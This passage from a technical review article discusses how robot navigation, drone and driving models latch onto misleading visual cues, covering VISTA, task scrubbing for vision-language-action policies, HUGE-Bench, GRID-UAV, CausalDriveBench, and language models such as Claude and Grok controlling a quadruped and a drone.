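Three of the same researchers then helped build a model with much broader visual pretraining. *VISTA* (Guerrier, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) uses DINOv3, an image encoder (the part of a network that turns an image into features) trained on a very large collection of images without human labels.

VISTA also receives the robot's recent movements, because navigation models of this kind usually plan in steps of no fixed length. The robot multiplies each planned step by its own step length, which is its top speed divided by the number of commands per second. At 0.4 m/s and four commands per second, a step is 10 centimetres. The same plan produces a different path on a slower robot, and the model can't reliably infer the step length from images alone. On a sharp turn, ViNT succeeded in all three trials at 0.4 m/s but collided in every trial at half and a quarter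 of that speed.

In the main indoor test, the target was again the third in a row of identical-looking doors, this time on a 36-metre route with two tight doorways at the end. ViNT headed for the second door in four of five trials and collided in all five. VISTA headed for the third door and completed the route every time. Without its movement history, VISTA still identified the correct door but collided in all five trials, so finding the target and steering safely to it required different improvements.

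VISTA also completed all three trials in a field between symmetrical rows of bushes, where ViNT succeeded once and NoMaD never did. In another test, a door that was open in the stored photographs was closed when the robot arrived. In all five trials, VISTA stopped and waited for the door to open.

This is good evidence that a better model has less trouble with look-alike places, but it doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. Guerrier and colleagues also trained VISTA on a wider range of image spacings and changed how it measures distance to the goal. To find out how much DINOv3 contributed, they would have to change only the encoder.

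### When the image overrides the instruction

The written instruction to a vision-language-action model can specify which of several similar things is the target. This helps only if the instruction affects the action. In the LIBERO test, where each task appears at the other task's camera angle, Gerigk and colleagues compared several such models with and without a remedy called task scrubbing:

| Model | Followed the camera angle | Success | Followed the angle, with scrubbing | Success, with scrubbing |
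|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% | 10% | 0% | 73% |
| MiniVLA | 100% | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| π0 | 99% | 0% | 0% | 48% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 0% | 28% | 28% |

A more capable pretrained model is not necessarily less prone to shortcuts. SmolVLA is much smaller than π0 and π0.5, but it was the only one of these four models that did not follow the camera angle. When Gerigk and colleagues replaced its image-and-language component with Qwen2.5-VL, which had the best average benchmark scores of the components they tested, the resulting policy rarely succeeded and often followed the camera angle.

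Task scrubbing works like the adversary that Wen and colleagues used against copycat policies, except that the additional network is trained to identify the task from the image features. Training keeps changing those features, so the instruction becomes a more reliable indicator of the task. A simple classifier could still identify the task from the images after training, so the method reduced the cue's influence but did not remove it.

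The method worked less well for π0.5. One of three training runs still followed the camera angle about 90% of the time, and success with the familiar angles fell from 66% to 45%.

The team tested a real robot with instructions to place a cup on the left or the right. In training, a purple cup and a blue towel in the background always appeared with the instruction "left", and a green cup without the towel always appeared with "right". When the team swapped these cues, a SmolVLA variant followed them instead of the instruction in every trial. With task scrubbing, it followed the instruction and succeeded in every trial. The team trained only one model for each condition, a serious limitation because the results of π0.5 varied so much between runs.

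Gerigk and colleagues also propose a way to detect such shortcuts without running the robot. Let *h* be the model's internal state just before it chooses an action in a swapped scene. Let *c*<sub>task</sub> be the average state for the training scenes with the same instruction, and *c*<sub>cue</sub> the average for those with the same camera angle. The action margin is

$$m=\frac{\lVert h-c_{\mathrm{task}}\rVert-\lVert h-c_{\mathrm{cue}}\rVert}{\lVert c_{\mathrm{task}}-c_{\mathrm{cue}}\rVert}$$

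If *h* is 3 units from the task average and 1 unit from the cue average, and the averages are 4 units apart, the margin is 0.5. A positive margin means the model represents the scene as more similar to the one with the same camera angle. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint, a higher margin correlated strongly with more shortcuts. An engineer could use this test to choose a pretrained model, but only for a cue that someone already suspects.

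Task scrubbing requires a task label for every demonstration, and the experiments involved at most two tasks. The method makes the policy rely more on the instruction, but an instruction such as "keep the wings level" doesn't indicate which line in the image is the horizon, so task scrubbing would not help with the ridge.

### Wrong landmarks from the air

Drones that follow written instructions have to find the right landmark in the image. *HUGE-Bench* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests them in simulated copies of four real places, using short commands such as one to inspect the building on the left. For that command, the drone has to find the building, fly to it, descend, circle it and return.

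The best model, π0.5, covered 58% of the reference path on average. In one common type of failure, π0 flew the correct manoeuvre around the wrong landmark, so its path was "geometrically plausible but semantically incorrect". Checks for collisions or jerky flight would not catch this error. The benchmark's failure analysis gives examples of the error but not its frequency.

More detailed instructions raised π0.5's coverage to 70%. Adding depth images reduced the share of flights with a collision from 1.8% to 1.3% but did not improve coverage. A plausible reason is that depth images show a building's shape and distance but not whether it is the one in the instruction, so they would not stop the model from flying to the wrong landmark.

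On HUGE-Bench's building inspection task, models that started from pretrained weights consistently did better than the same models trained from scratch, although most of the robot data used in pretraining did not come from drones. The comparison covers only this task, and it does not show whether the pretrained models did better because they chose the right building more often.

In *GRID-UAV*, Khan, Kareem and colleagues (2026) examined failures on longer simulated flights, averaging 256 metres. Their drones receive a description of the target and images from a forward and a downward camera. A small tree nearby can look the same as a large tree far away, so the team tried to give the policy information about distance. Simply adding estimated depth as another input made almost no difference. The success rate was 42.5% with depth and 42.6% without it.

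Two other methods worked better. The explicit method converts the estimated distances into positions relative to the drone. It keeps four distances for each small patch of the image, because an average can be meaningless. In one patch, a utility pole was 11 metres away and the background 51 metres, so the average would have placed the surface in empty air. The implicit method trains the policy's image features to resemble those of a network that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes. On 958 flights over a map that was absent from training, the results were:

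| Outcome | Implicit | Explicit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 38.3% | 40.1% | 42.7% |
| Collision before reaching the target | 35.0% | 28.0% | 26.7% |
| Hovered too high above the target | 5.1% | 9.8% | 7.7% |
| Stopped in the wrong place | 16–17% | 16–17% | 16–17% |

Better information about distance reduced collisions, but the share of flights that stopped in the wrong place stayed the same. In these flights, the drone came within 20 metres of the target but stopped farther away. It could have mistaken another object for the target or flown past it, and the analysis does not separate these causes. The policy also received a rough direction to the target at every step, calculated from the target's true position. A drone without this help would probably stop in the wrong place more often.

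### Reasoning in words

Some driving models write out their reasoning before they plan a path. Having to name the pedestrian as the reason for braking might make a model rely less on an irrelevant mailbox.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models identify the objects that matter in a driving scene. It labels an object as active if removing it would change how the car is driving, dormant if it could soon start to matter, and a distractor otherwise. At a junction, a green light might be active, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb dormant, and a car parked on the shoulder a distractor. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing.

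Across 13 models, those that answered more questions correctly did not plan noticeably better paths. The correlation between answer accuracy and path error was only −0.1. However, the models were very different from one another, so reasoning could still affect planning within any one of them. In a more direct test, replacing the written reasoning of the driving model Alpamayo-1.5 with texts that prescribed contradictory behaviour did not change its planned path, but the test used only one scene.

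Fine-tuning for driving may even remove useful knowledge. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9% of the questions correctly, while Cosmos-Reason-2, the general model that shares its language component, answered 70.6%. In another such pair, the driving model OpenREAD was only 2.3 points worse than its general counterpart. Chembu and colleagues attribute the differences to what each model's training rewarded. On average, the driving models were 6.8 points less accurate on distractors than on active objects, while the general models were 6.5 points more accurate on distractors. This suggests that driving models tend to treat conspicuous but irrelevant objects as important. But answers in the wrong format counted as errors, so the scores also depend on how well a model can still answer questions in the required format.

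In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) fine-tuned five open models on accident videos to choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping speed. To study the effect of counterfactual reasoning, they trained the models with and without a step that considers whether the accident would still have happened without its apparent cause.

The reasoning mainly made the models more cautious. On ordinary videos without accidents, one of them, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, chose to stop or slow down 69% of the time with the reasoning and 25% without it. Adding a text about a hazard to these videos raised the 69% to 72%, but adding a harmless text raised it to 79%, so the model was not simply responding to words about danger.

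Oh and Lee then hid parts of the accident videos. The model with the reasoning step changed its decision in 52% of cases when they hid the object that caused the accident, 55% when they hid irrelevant objects, and 52% when they hid parts of the background. People changed their decisions mostly when the cause was hidden. This is strong evidence that the reasoning did not make the model's decisions depend on the cause of the accident. But a model that changes about half of its decisions when part of the background is hidden is unstable in general. The models also had at most seven billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

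A driving model can score better by being more cautious, even if it uses the scene no better. On a general driving dataset, a model trained with counterfactual reasoning planned to move at least 30 centimetres sideways in 3.1% of cases, compared with 8.9% for one trained without it. Most of the human drivers' paths in this dataset are straight, so planning fewer sideways movements can reduce the average error. An intervention test is therefore still necessary, even when a model scores well and gives a written explanation.

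### General-purpose models that control robots

General-purpose language models can also control robots, and they have much broader knowledge than a steering network. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) let several of these models direct a real four-legged robot while a separate program moved its legs. In one test, the robot had to find a table marked with a large blue X. Grok 4.1 Fast detected the table's reflection in a glass door and sent the robot towards the door, and the team had to stop it. The reflection looked like the target but was in the wrong place. The model may well be able to explain how reflections work, but it still made this error.

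A visual aid can also become a false cue. The team drew a green crosshair at the centre of the camera image to help Claude Opus 4.6 steer. The crosshair sometimes helped, but in one run the model concluded that a bin was out of the way because it appeared to the left of the crosshair. The bin was directly in front of the robot, which walked into it and dragged it along.

In simulation, a compass reading improved navigation for every model configuration that Berman and colleagues tested, while most additional visual aids had little effect. A larger reasoning budget usually made little difference too. Claude Mythos Preview was an exception, with a navigation score that ranged from 40 to 54 out of 100 across reasoning settings and was highest with the most reasoning.

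Newer models also get more information from images. When written descriptions replaced the images in a manipulation test, older Claude models did better, but Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse. Still, no model could guide the real robot around one loop of the office corridors by vision alone, partly because they missed turnings or misjudged whether they had already turned.

In *Project Pilot*, a collaboration between Anthropic and Andon Labs, language models wrote programs to make a drone find and follow a person in an office. Andon Labs divided the job into five parts: building a map from video, locating the drone on it, flying between rooms, detecting the person and following them. It compared each model's programs with a baseline its staff had developed with AI help. Claude Fable 5 did best of the 15 models and beat the baseline on every part except mapping, where it reached about 47%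 of the baseline.

When Fable 5 controlled the real drone, it followed a person more closely than the baseline did, but it couldn't navigate between rooms. In one attempt, it flew the drone at a wall it had misidentified as a doorway. Anthropic attributes the navigation failure to errors in the map that compounded when the drone located itself and planned its path.

Unlike a policy that steers towards a door-shaped patch in an image, the software builds a three-dimensional model of the office, extracts a flat obstacle map from it and plans a path through the gaps. If the model of a wall has a hole in it, the planner treats the hole as a doorway. A correct map could lead to the same crash if the drone's estimated position were a metre off, because the real doorway would be a metre from its calculated position. Anthropic does not identify an image feature that looked like a doorway, so the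 crash may not have involved a look-alike. A forward-facing distance sensor could have detected the wall in either case.

Newer models did better on all five parts of the task, so the map-building problem may not last long. But Fable 5 beat the baseline on four parts only in its best runs, and on three on average. Anthropic estimates that models take about six months to do consistently what they first manage once. The tests also took place on one office floor at low speed, so they can't show how often such a system would mistake a wall for a doorway in other buildings.
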